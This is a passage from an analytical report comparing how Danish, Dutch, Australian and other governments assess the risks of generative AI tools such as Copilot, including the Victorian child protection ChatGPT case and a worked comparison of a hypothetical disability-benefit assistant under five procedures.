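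That is hard to accept for false answers. The agencies call errors an unavoidable result of Copilot's design, and note that its content filter has not been tested in Danish. They expect human review, monitoring and up-to-date source documents to stop errors from reaching a decision. These measures should help, but no authority had yet tried them, so "almost out of the question" is a strong claim. The Danish scale, like the one in the British *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, doesn't state how many uses it covers. If 10,000 officials each drafted one decision a week with Copilot, and one draft in 100,000 led to a wrong decision, the tool would still cause about five wrong decisions a year.

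The safeguards are nevertheless more specific than those in most approval records. Reviewers must check the facts, the legal rules and the reasoning, and look for relevant material that Copilot left out. They must practise on examples of AI output that contain errors. A second person reviews selected cases and new types of case. Authorities must monitor how often caseworkers change Copilot's drafts, because a very low rate may mean that nobody is really checking. Before the full rollout, each authority must run a two-month pilot with selected staff.

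The assessment leaves much of the detail to each authority, and it is not always clear which use a safeguard applies to. In discussing false answers, the agencies seem to have swapped two use cases, linking the support chat to wrong decisions and citizens' cases to misleading advice. Under risk 3, they list human review before legal casework as a safeguard for the support chat, which is not supposed to handle cases. An authority that copied the list without correcting it could apply the review to the wrong use.

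The data protection officer, Laurits Ketscher, praised the assessment as thorough but warned that much of the reduction in risk depends on management, instructions, staff behaviour and human control. He applied this warning to nine of the eleven risks. The other two are Microsoft using data to train AI models, which its contract forbids, and profiling, for which the agencies rely on the safeguards for risk 3, one of the nine. He also warned that Copilot could come to steer decisions in practice, a risk that could grow over time. He still concluded that authorities can use Copilot lawfully if they implement the measures and follow them in practice.

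The list of eleven omits a common problem. Copilot can open only what its user can open, but it makes forgotten files easy to find. Norway's data protection regulator, which the Danish agencies quote, describes Copilot as a "clone" of the user and says that organisations very often store personal data where unauthorised colleagues can reach it. The Danish agencies did not rate this risk because they assumed that each authority has effective, up-to-date access controls or will put them in place before it starts. An authority whose shared folders are open to the wrong staff therefore cannot rely on the ratings until it has fixed its access controls.

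The second version is dated 23 February 2026, but the agencies say that they updated it for Microsoft's terms only up to 15 November 2024. Elsewhere they cite a data protection agreement from September 2025, so they had seen at least some newer terms. They plan to revise the assessment every year.

### The same risks in both countries

The Danish ratings below are for citizens' cases.

| Risk | Netherlands, December 2024 | Netherlands, September 2025 | Denmark, before safeguards | Denmark, after safeguards |
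| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False information | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Staff trust the output too much | Part of the risk above | Part of the risk above | High | Medium |
| Microsoft stores usage data for too long | High | Medium | Not listed | Not listed |
| Microsoft does not document usage data | High | Low | Not listed | Not listed |
| Microsoft answers access requests incompletely | High | Low | Not listed | Not listed |
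| Web search sends data to Microsoft | Not among the high risks | Not among the high or medium risks | High | Medium |

The first Dutch assessment covered the enterprise licence, and the update covered the education licence. Danish authorities buy Copilot through a reseller, with Microsoft's data protection terms and some negotiated amendments. In all three cases Copilot can read internal documents, so differences in licence account for little of the difference in ratings.

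The different ratings for web search probably reflect different settings. Dutch advisers tell organisations to turn off the connection to Bing, although the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst warns that this makes answers less accurate. The Danish agencies list guidelines, training, monitoring and a gradual rollout as safeguards for this risk, but not switching the function off. They argue that Copilot sends only short search queries, not whole files, and that officials know not to type personal data into search engines. But Copilot writes the search query from the official's prompt, so the official's experience with search engines may be of limited help.

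Privacy Company intercepted traffic and examined what Microsoft returned, which led it to focus on usage data. The Danish agencies based their risk ratings mainly on Microsoft's documentation and regulators' guidance. Usage data is not among their eleven risks, but they may still have considered it, because their Copilot assessment builds on their September 2024 assessment of selected Microsoft 365 applications and cloud services.

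**Judgement.** The two countries differed most in how they counted safeguards. In 2024 SLM Rijk gave no credit for measures Microsoft had not agreed to, so the risks stayed high. The Danish agencies rated the risk as it would be once each authority had taken every measure on the list. The Dutch approach moved closer to the Danish one in 2025, when Privacy Company gave Microsoft some credit for announced measures and made the low ratings depend on what institutions did.

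Both countries now rate false information as a medium risk. The Dutch rating is provisional, and further work by Microsoft could lower it. In Denmark, medium is the lowest possible rating for a very serious harm, because even an "unlikely" event scores 3. Improvements in Copilot could therefore lower the Danish rating only if the agencies also judged that the harm had become less serious.

### Wrong data about a person and wrong decisions

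A DPIA assesses risks to people whose data an organisation processes, so some errors are borderline cases for it. Suppose an official asks Copilot to draft a decision on a benefit claim, and an error in the draft causes the applicant to lose the benefit. If the draft gives the wrong income for the applicant, it contains inaccurate personal data, and the agency may be in breach of the GDPR even if someone corrects the decision later. If it gives the wrong income limit, it misstates the law, but every fact about the applicant is correct.

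The Dutch risk covers inaccurate and incomplete personal data, so it fits the first error better than the second. The Danish agencies cover both, because they define risk 4 by its result, a wrong decision or wrong advice. They include the case of an employee who asks the support chat about parental leave, gets the rules wrong and plans around them. This is a broad reading of what a DPIA covers, but it is closer to what matters to the person affected.

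The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency can't avoid that restriction just by having an official send the letter. Ketscher stressed that the test is how staff use Copilot in practice, regardless of the agency's policies. An agency writing a DPIA before rollout can only predict that use, so the figures on how often caseworkers change drafts will be better evidence than the original rating.

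Other questions fall outside a DPIA. PONT noted that the Dutch assessment did not examine the risk of exposing secret or commercially sensitive information, and the method does not cover dependence on a foreign supplier either. In May 2026 the Dutch members of parliament El Boujdaini and Neijenhuis asked ministers about a report that the benefits agency UWV would replace Le Chat, a European assistant, with a pilot of Microsoft Copilot Chat (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). They asked how the choice fitted the government's aim of digital sovereignty. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full DPIA. If so, an agency that chose a European product for the sake of sovereignty would have less published evidence about the product's privacy risks.

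## Australia: a risk rating before and after safeguards, and a use nobody assessed

The Danish agencies approved Copilot based on the risk they expected to remain once every safeguard was in place. Australia's federal government bases an agency's main duties on the risk before new safeguards are added, so an agency cannot avoid those duties by promising to add safeguards. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital policy for federal bodies, published the current version of its AI policy on 1 December 2025. It also supplies the AI impact assessment tool, the form that agencies fill in.

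The tool can only rate a use that someone proposes. In 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a court report, and no assessment covered that use.

### Which uses need an assessment

The duty applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments, according to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. They must check each new use case against five criteria while they are still designing it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) sets these out, and meeting any one of them is enough:

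- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these.
- The public may deal directly with the AI, or feel significant effects from its output, without human review.
- The AI is designed to use personal, sensitive or security classified information.
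- DTA has declared the use an elevated risk.

In Australia, a tool built to summarise people's case files meets the fourth criterion whatever the official does with the summary. An agency there would therefore gain little by arguing, as an American agency can, that the summary is not a principal basis for a decision. It is less clear whether general assistants meet the criterion. Copilot can read personal data in any file its user can open, but an agency could say that it is not designed for that purpose.

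The DTA excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checkers and web searches with AI features. An agency can adopt an out-of-scope tool if it follows existing privacy and security rules, but the Australian Government requires it to check again if the tool's scope, usage or operation changes materially. "Usage" could cover staff coming to rely more heavily on a tool, which the Canadian examples of a significant change don't include.

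Agencies have 12 months from the policy's start to begin assessing new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. They may therefore be using some tools every day that they have not yet assessed, without breaching the policy.

### From the matrix to the duties

An assessing officer, who may be a project officer from the team that wants the tool, rates eight kinds of risk. They include reduced access to government services, unfair discrimination and stereotyping. For each one the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence and looks up the rating in a matrix. This is the matrix from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which the pilot version of the tool also used:

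| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

Only six of the 25 combinations are rated low, and a risk with a major consequence is never rated low, however unlikely it is. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, so a single high rating makes it high. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, zeros in some areas can offset a high score in another. When officers are unsure or disagree, DTA tells them to choose the higher rating, whereas Canadian teams that do not know an answer pick the option with the lowest score.

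Suppose an agency wants a tool to draft replies to people who ask by email whether they qualify for a payment. The likelihoods and consequences below are assumptions, as are the low ratings for the other five risks.

| Risk | Inherent rating | New safeguard | Residual rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong reply stops someone from claiming | Possible, major: high | An officer checks each reply against the rules | Unlikely, major: medium |
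| People who write poor English get worse replies | Possible, moderate: medium | The team tests the tool on emails from varied groups | Unlikely, moderate: medium |
| A reply stereotypes a group | Unlikely, minor: low | None | Unlikely, minor: low |

The overall inherent rating is high and the residual rating is medium. More checking could not bring the first risk down to low, because even a rare event with a major consequence is rated medium. The testing makes the second risk less likely but does not change its rating. If the agency limited the tool to questions about office opening hours, it could reasonably call a wrong reply insignificant, and a likelihood of "possible" would then give a low rating.

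The inherent rating determines what the agency has to do:

| Inherent rating | Before deployment | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The approving officer can endorse the use without a full assessment | Monitor the use and update the assessment after material changes |
| Medium | Complete a full assessment, change the use until it rates low, or drop it. Consider oversight by a board or senior executive | As for low |
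| High | As for medium, but a board or senior executive must oversee the use. Tell the agency's accountable official the reasons, the mitigations and the residual risk | As for low, and report the use to DTA and review it at least every 12 months |

A high rating requires more senior people to review the use and keep reviewing it, but does not forbid it. The full assessment covers fairness, testing, privacy, explanations and ways to challenge a result, but DTA only recommends that agencies set measurable standards for a tool to meet. An agency could therefore complete every section without deciding what error rate is too high.

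Inherent risk is defined as the risk with "only existing baseline or standard controls" in place, which also leaves some room for argument about which controls count. In the example, officials may already have to check every letter before it goes out. If the team counts that check as a standard control, it could rate a harmful reply "unlikely" from the start, and the inherent rating would fall from high to medium. A strict assessor would object that checking a machine's draft is a different task from checking a colleague's.

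### The pilot

DTA tried out a draft of the tool from September to November 2024 with 21 agencies that volunteered. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, they included the Taxation Office, the Department of Home Affairs and Services Australia, as well as small bodies such as the Murray Darling Basin Authority, and DTA itself. They reported assessing 43 use cases, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* divides as follows:

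- 22 were low-risk uses that stopped after the initial rating.
- 14 went on to the longer assessment, some of them only as an exercise.
- For seven, the agency did not say how far it had gone.

Only two of the 43 had a high risk rating. None of the 14 longer assessments was finished or got through the legal review, which usually takes legal teams at least several weeks. The pilot therefore gives fair evidence about the quick route for simple tools but little evidence about the route for risky ones.

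Agencies mostly chose early-stage ideas that involved no sensitive data. DTA reads this as caution, but it also raises the more troubling possibility that some officers rated uses as low-risk when they should have rated them higher. The longer assessment might have corrected such mistakes, but officers who gave a low rating did not have to complete it.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) collected 23 survey responses from 16 of the agencies. The risk rating was the section most often named as difficult, in 43% of responses. Officers told DTA that the rating was subjective and depended on what the assessor already knew. DTA reported that less experienced officers tended to underrate or overlook risks they were not aware of. The draft also told officers to rate each risk "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments", so they had to judge the danger and the value of the safeguards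 at once. Two officers who agreed about the danger could give different ratings because one trusted the safeguards more.

About two-thirds of respondents said the tool had revealed risks that existing processes would have missed, and 41% said the assessment had led to changes in the project. Nearly 90% had completed the form within five working days, though one assessment took more than 20 days and involved over 20 officials. DTA was studying how easy the form was to use. It did not have several officers rate the same use independently, which would have measured how far their ratings differed.

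The ease of approval varied too. Agencies that sent assessments to their chief information officer found sign-off fairly simple, while senior executives in the policy or business area needed more briefing and time. The executives may have known less about AI, or asked harder questions because they would be accountable for the results.

DTA published its findings in November 2025 and changed the tool. Officers now rate inherent risk first. The criterion about influencing decisions now covers only administrative decisions, because agencies had complained that the earlier wording could cover almost everything government does. DTA had also considered a checklist of features that would automatically raise a use above low risk. Its December guidance describes each consequence level but still leaves officers to choose the level.

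New South Wales went further with a new framework that replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" and could cut an evaluation from days to under half an hour, as iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Officials answer 16 questions, and their answers determine the risk level and the mandatory actions, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. This should make ratings more uniform, but they still depend on how officials answer. The Canadian payroll department also used a fixed points system, yet it rated the economic impact of a pay tool as "little to no impact".

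### What the public can see

Agencies must keep an internal register of their in-scope uses, but the policy doesn't require them to publish it. Completed assessments of actual generative tools are hard to find. The Department of Finance runs GovAI Chat, a general assistant that the government plans to offer to everyone in the federal public service, but it does not appear to have published an impact or privacy assessment for the tool. The department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* says that the department supports its staff in "low-risk use cases", but gives no rating or reasons.

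Finance released two versions of its staff rules for AI, from March and April 2026, in response to a freedom of information request. The tool an employee may use depends on the classification of the data, not on the task, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. Staff may use public chatbots and Copilot Chat only for non-sensitive information. They may use the full version of Copilot in its "work mode" for sensitive and protected information if they have formally registered the use case, and personal information requires a privacy threshold assessment first, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*.

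Otherwise the public has to rely on transparency statements, short web pages in which each agency describes its use of AI in general. Treasury's statement, as archived by ANU Cybernetics, names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as its approved products and mentions "low-risk use cases" in an exploratory stage, again with no assessment to support that description. The Department of Social Services gives more examples, such as summarising contracts and risk registers and transcribing parliamentary hearings, and promises that a person checks all output before anyone acts on it. In January 2026 the same department listed most of the policy's requirements as still "In development", according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. That site tracks changes in the statements and summarises them with a language model, so its wording may not match the originals.

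The statements can change quickly. Until October 2026, the national privacy regulator declared that it did not use AI. In its new statement, summarised in APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, it discloses using AI in regulatory and case management, including for summarising, and promises to report high-risk uses to DTA. The date of the last update was left as "XXXXX". In February 2026, the disability services regulator also replaced a "no AI" statement, disclosing Copilot Chat and a plan to use a language model to annotate complaints and reports of serious incidents (APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*). Complaints about disability care contain sensitive personal data, so the plan almost certainly needs an impact assessment, but the statement says only that AI makes no regulatory decisions.

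Agencies can also remove commitments from their statements. When the Department of Veterans' Affairs rewrote its statement in February 2026, it added a plan to trial a tool that reads claims documents, with decisions left to trained staff. It removed its commitments to identify and mitigate risks and to monitor how staff use AI, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. The department may still do both under the federal policy.

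### A court report written with ChatGPT

State agencies do not follow the federal policy, and until late October 2023 Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing had no specific rules for generative AI. Shortly before then, a child protection worker used ChatGPT, then a free public tool, to help draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The court uses such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and where the child should live.

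The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which enforces the state's privacy law, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The worker's report mentioned that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes. Later, it presented the doll as a strength of the parents, who had given the child "age-appropriate toys".

The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it, noticed the odd language and weak risk assessment, and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT. The department investigated, withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

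The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details. Colleagues had described demonstrations in which the worker typed in clients' names, and the suspect passages of the report were full of names. Someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed all the names and then put them back. OVIC could not check this directly, because only the holder of a ChatGPT account can see its history.

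The department then tried to find out how far the practice had spread:

| Method | What it showed | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews with the worker's team | Colleagues had known of the worker's use for three to four months, possibly longer | Nobody else admitted using it |
| Review of 796 cases the unit had handled in a year | 100 cases with signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling or overly positive language | Reviewers could not always tell ChatGPT from poor practice, and sometimes disagreed |
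| Web logs for July to December 2023 | Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website | The logs did not show what anyone typed or did with the answers |
| An email in April 2024 asking those employees for examples of their use | Ten replies, mentioning tasks such as translation and document writing | About 99% did not answer |

The true number of cases involving generative AI could be higher or lower than 100. Some of the 100 probably contain only bad human writing, and a careful user would have left no signs. Counting every visitor in the logs would overstate use for casework, since many may have been curious or doing something harmless, and would leave out anyone who used a private phone.

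When the worker wrote the report, around September 2023, the department relied on general rules: a policy on acceptable use of technology, online courses on privacy and security, and the public service code of conduct. It had also covered the risks of generative AI in three sessions for managers in May, and expected them to pass the message on. On 25 October it issued guidance specific to generative AI, which told staff not to enter client information in public tools or use them for child protection queries. OVIC found the content broadly suitable but criticised the advice that staff should weigh the risks and benefits themselves, because the department had not trained them to do so.

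OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, one on the accuracy of personal information and one on its security. OVIC's deputy commissioner concluded that policy and guidance alone could not manage the risk in child protection work.

A compliance notice of 3 September 2024 required the department to tell child protection staff not to use generative AI tools for official work. By 5 November it had to block 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, scan regularly for new ones and stop these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had to keep these controls in place for two years and report four times on how well they worked. Generative features built into common search engines were exempt, so staff could still use them to produce similar text.

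The department accepted the breaches and the order, but called the case isolated and wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found staff doing so.

The duty to maintain the blocks expired on 5 November 2026, but the privacy principles still apply. OVIC had invited the department to apply for changes earlier if the technology or its controls improved, but it does not appear to have published an amendment or any decision on what should follow. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (June 2026), which refers to the case, warns agencies that putting personal information into public tools may breach several of the privacy principles. It also treats generating personal information with a tool as collecting it, so even an invented detail about a parent creates its own legal duties.

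### Uses that nobody proposes

If the department had proposed using ChatGPT to draft protection reports, any risk assessment procedure should have flagged it as risky. Under the federal Australian criteria, the use involves personal data and could seriously harm a child. When the consequence is severe, the matrix gives a high rating for any likelihood above "rare". But the federal policy places the assessment in the design phase, and there is no design phase, project team or approving officer when one employee opens a website. Nearly 900 people had visited the ChatGPT site, but this use would not have appeared on a register of AI uses even if the department had kept one in 2023.

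Ordinary monitoring may not close this gap. The federal Attorney-General's Department, for instance, lists "monitoring authorised use of AI tools" among its controls, according to the copy of its statement kept by ANU Cybernetics. This could catch misuse of an approved tool but not use of an unapproved one.

One remedy is to give staff a secure assistant so that they have less reason to use a public one. This is part of the case for GovAI Chat, whose responses are meant to be "auditable", according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *GovAI Chat*. An agency that can read the record does not have to guess from American spelling whether staff used AI. A secure tool also keeps the names out of an outside company's public service.

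But it would not have prevented the mistake about the doll. A model inside the department's own network can misread a case file just as badly, which is presumably why OVIC's order also covered Microsoft 365 Copilot. The department agreed that poorly checked output from "secure and sanctioned" tools puts the accuracy of its data at significant risk. A worker can also take an assistant approved for low-risk office work and use it to draft a court report, a task the approval does not cover. This happened in the United States when veterans' clinicians wrote medical notes with a general chat tool.

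Finance requires staff to register a use before giving Copilot sensitive information. Staff have an incentive to register because doing so permits work they could not otherwise do with the tool. The Victorian employees who received the email in April 2024 had no such incentive, since answering could only get them into trouble.

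## One tool put through five procedures

The Canadian pay assistant, the American chat tools and the Danish version of Copilot do different work, so their ratings cannot show whether the procedures agree. Applying each country's rules to one invented tool gives a fairer comparison.

The tool helps an agency decide claims for a disability benefit. A commercial language model, running in the agency's own cloud account, reads the claimant's application form, doctors' letters, earnings records and notes of phone calls. It writes a one-page summary and suggests one of four next steps: approve, refuse, ask for more evidence, or arrange a medical examination. About 500 caseworkers use it on 200,000 claims a year, or roughly two per caseworker each working day. They can open the full file, and they sign every decision. Claimants can appeal.

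If we also assume that 5% of the summaries contain an error that could change the outcome, and that caseworkers catch 95% of those errors, there would be 10,000 flawed summaries and 500 wrong decisions a year.

### The five results

| Procedure | In scope? | Question that settles the result | Likely result | Who signs | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada: AIA | Yes, it gives an officer a summary and a recommendation | What share of the 169 risk points do the answers earn? | Level II or III | The department approves the AIA; in 2024, Level III also needed its top official | The answers and score, plus a peer review or a summary of one |
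| United States: M-25-21 | Yes, OMB lists benefit decisions | Is the output a principal basis for the decision? | High-impact, or presumed high-impact and rebutted | The official who accepts the risk, or the one who writes the rebuttal | An inventory entry, with answers on safeguards if the tool is high-impact and deployed |
| United Kingdom: ATRS | Yes, it meaningfully assists a decision | None, because the record has no rating | A transparency record | The department clears the text and names a senior responsible owner | The model, the main risks and the safeguards |
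| European data protection law: DPIA | Yes, it processes health data on a large scale | How likely is serious harm after safeguards? | Medium or high residual risk | The agency's management, after its data protection officer's advice | Nothing, unless the agency chooses to publish |
| Australia: impact assessment | Yes, on three of the five criteria | Which consequence and likelihood does the officer choose for the worst of eight risks? | Medium or high inherent risk | An approving officer; a board or senior executive oversees a high-risk use | Nothing about this tool specifically |

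All five procedures cover the tool, and none forbids it. A British claimant could read about the model and its risks but would find no rating. An Australian agency would have a rating but could keep it within government. The Australian duty is the newest, and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) gives agencies until 15 December 2026 to introduce the assessments.

The signatures mean different things. An American official accepts the tool's remaining risk, an Australian approving officer endorses the ratings, and British officials only clear a text for publication. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed in 2024 that the assistant deputy minister responsible for a system should also sign a report confirming that the system complies with the directive.

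### Where honest assessors could differ

In Canada, two careful teams could assess the benefit tool differently, one at Level II and the other at Level III. The pay assistant scored 43% before its deduction, without any points for its algorithm or type of decision. The benefit tool would probably earn points in both areas, so its raw score could easily be around 50%. If it scored 90 out of 169, or 53%, then 62 mitigation points would earn a deduction that lowers the score to 45%, which is Level II. With 61 points, it would get no deduction and be Level III. The deduction would decide the level for any raw score from 85 to 99.

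Some of the answers behind that score are also debatable. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about whether the system makes assessments that require judgement or discretion. A team could answer yes because suggesting that a disability claim be refused takes judgement, or no because the caseworker exercises the judgement. A team that bought its model may not know whether the training data is biased. It can answer "Unsure" on the form, but Treasury Board generally tells teams to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer.

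The 2025 text distinguishes promised safeguards from completed ones by changing the tense of several questions with the project's stage. A team designing a tool states whether it will test performance for different groups of clients, and a team about to launch states whether it has.

Officials acting in good faith could reach the most different results in the United States. One could decide that caseworkers with two claims a day have time to rely on the file, and rebut the presumption. Another could decide that the summary and the suggestion are also a principal basis, in which case the tool would need all seven safeguards. OMB tells agencies to consider the AI's specific output when they apply the definition, which favours the second official, because a suggestion to refuse is much closer to a decision than a summary is.

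British officials have less room to disagree about scope, because the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* is a transparency record for a tool that affects an individual's benefit much less directly than this one does. That tool drafts fraud risk assessments for specialists. Officials could still disagree about the risk score under the separate *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, because the score depends on which event they rate, as it did for the asylum summariser. With an impact of 4, this tool scores 4 for a wrong decision on a particular claim (a 0.25% chance) and 20 for at least one wrong decision in a year.

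In a DPIA, the same choice can determine whether the agency must consult the regulator before it starts. On the Danish scale, losing a benefit would be "very serious", a severity of 3. An assessor considering one claim could call a wrong decision "unlikely" and rate the risk medium (3 × 1). An assessor considering a year's claims would expect 500 wrong decisions, call the event "expected" and rate the risk high (3 × 4).

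Australian officers have to choose a consequence level as well as a likelihood. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* describes minor harm as isolated incidents that mildly affect the public, and major harm as significant public harm that causes distress and may do lasting damage. A wrongful refusal is isolated but can do lasting damage to the claimant. If the likelihood is "possible", the risk is rated medium when the harm is classed as minor and high when it is classed as major.

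The wording on privacy leads to another disagreement. Four of the five levels describe errors or breaches, but the severe level also covers using sensitive personal information in a way "likely to draw public criticism" when people have little choice about it. A literal reader could apply that to a model that reads disabled people's medical records, even if it never leaks anything. Because the tool would read those records in normal operation, the rating would be high. An officer who considers only breaches might choose "moderate" and "unlikely", which gives medium. DTA's advice is to choose the higher rating when officers working together cannot agree.

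### Changing one feature at a time

Each row changes one feature of the original tool and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Canada | United States | United Kingdom | European data protection law | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool no longer suggests a next step | In scope, perhaps with fewer points | Easier to rate as not high-impact | In scope, with an edited record | DPIA still needed | In scope, with little change in rating |
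| It also answers claimants directly | Depends on whether its answers support a decision | Depends on whether an answer is an agency action | In scope on a second ground | Risk rises because nobody checks the answers | Meets a fourth criterion, and the rating may rise |
| The supplier replaces the model | New AIA if capabilities change | Reassessment if the change is significant and the use is high-impact | The record is wrong until someone edits it | Review if the risk changes | Re-validation after a material change |
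| It can close claims by itself | More risk points; allowed at Level II in 2024 | Very hard to rate as not high-impact | In scope, with an edited record | Restricted by the rule on solely automated decisions | Generally needs express authority in law |

**Removing the suggestion** matters most in the United States, because it weakens the argument that the output is a principal basis for the decision. In Canada, the summary alone keeps the tool in scope. The summary can also still cause much of the harm. If it leaves out a doctor's letter, the caseworker may refuse the claim even though the tool didn't suggest refusing it.

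**Answering claimants directly** may fall outside rules written for decisions. Suppose a claimant asks whether to send a second medical report, and the tool wrongly says there is no need. In Canada, one team could call this part of the decision process, because it affects the evidence that the officer sees. Another could treat the tool as exempt, like a chatbot that directs people to government websites. In the United States, OMB's list covers the ability to apply for benefits, but the AI still has to be a principal basis for an agency's decision or action, and the choice to send nothing is the claimant's. The Australian policy is clearer because it covers tools that may interact with the public without human review.

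**Replacing the model** may happen without any decision by the agency. The Government of Canada counts an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities as a significant modification, but it does not count retraining that leaves those capabilities largely unchanged. A supplier's newer model could fit either description. Even if the department completes a new AIA, the new model might make twice as many errors without changing the score, because most risk questions concern the decision, the data and the type of algorithm. If caseworkers still caught 95% of the errors, wrong decisions would then rise from 500 to 1,000 a year.

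OMB defines a significant modification as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This is a better test for a replaced model, but an agency has to run new evaluations to find out whether the old ones are misleading. OMB's rules on reassessment and monitoring also apply only to high-impact uses, so they would not require the agency whose official rebutted the presumption to test the new model.

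The Australian Government is the most explicit about suppliers. It says agencies should monitor vendors' changes and suggests using contracts to get information about updates. Neither is mandatory, so an agency might not learn of a new model until caseworkers notice that the summaries have changed.

**Letting the tool act by itself** produces the strongest response in Europe and Australia. Suppose the tool can request missing evidence and close a claim if nothing arrives within 28 days. Under the GDPR, the agency would need a legal basis for making such a decision without a person. DTA says in its guidance that automating an administrative decision under an Act generally requires express authority in legislation, and tells agencies to get legal advice.

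In Canada, this change alters one answer among 65 risk questions, from partial to full automation. The 2024 rules let a system decide alone at Level II but not at Level III, so a single mitigation point could have determined whether the tool with 90 raw points was allowed to close claims. In the United States, the agency could hardly deny that the output was a principal basis for the decision, so the change would remove the main disagreement about the rating. The agency could then proceed if it put the safeguards in place, including suitable human oversight.

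### Studies of agreement between assessors

The published studies test parts of this problem, but none had several officials rate the same government tool with one of the five procedures. The closest agreement was among raters who received a fixed set of facts. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry scored security threats to a payment system for AI agents. They practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire told them which system design to assume. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band about 92% of the time, and the raters matched the original rater in 111 of 120 ratings. Officials rating the benefit tool would have to settle many facts for themselves, such as how often caseworkers open the file.

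*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) is closer to that situation, because its two assessors had to judge the evidence for safeguards. It reports that they scored 30 controls from 0 to 3, gave the same score on 60% of them, and were within one level on all but one. Cohen's kappa was 0.58, using a version that corrects for chance agreement and weights disagreements in proportion to their size.

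Disagreements were most common when a document described a control but the assessors had no evidence to inspect that it was working. Doubtful cases received the lower score. A difference of one level was enough to separate medium from high in the Danish ratings for citizens' cases.

*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) gives a rough figure for agreement on risk categories rather than scores. Two researchers and a language model classified 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices under the EU's AI Act, and agreed on 85%. The researchers rated 58% of the uses high-risk and 41% low-risk, so raters guessing in those proportions would agree about half the time. The 85% is well above that, but it measures agreement with a language model on short descriptions, not between officials who know a system.

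The AI Act would raise similar questions about the benefit tool. It classes systems that help authorities judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, but exempts some that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment to the organisation that supplies or uses the system.

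Staff who have to apply those criteria find them difficult. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large company who classified their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Eleven did so while researchers watched. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Several of the observed employees answered questions about banned practices by imagining how someone could misuse the system instead of considering its intended purpose, which often led to a wrong classification. Each employee classified a different system, so the study does not measure how often employees agree.

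The form also influences what assessors notice. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) divided 38 university students into teams and gave each team one of three forms: Microsoft's, one from the US government's CIO Council, or the version of the Canadian AIA that the payroll department later used. Each team assessed one of two imaginary video chatbots, a general one or one that interviewed job applicants.

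Afterwards, five students who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several who used the American form worried about children, a subject only that form covered. The researchers did not measure how much teams using the same form agreed, and students in an 80-minute class know less about a system than the officials who run it. But the result suggests that two agencies could overlook different risks because they used different forms.

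Students also found the forms less suitable for the general chatbot than for the interviewer, especially the Canadian form, which requires a specific decision. In the Australian policy, DTA's definition of a use case addresses this problem by letting an agency either treat a product such as Copilot as one complex use, with the duties of its riskiest purpose, or assess each purpose separately. If caseworkers summarised benefit files with Copilot, the first approach could apply the high-risk rules to the whole product, while the second could apply them only to the benefit work, provided that someone had listed it.

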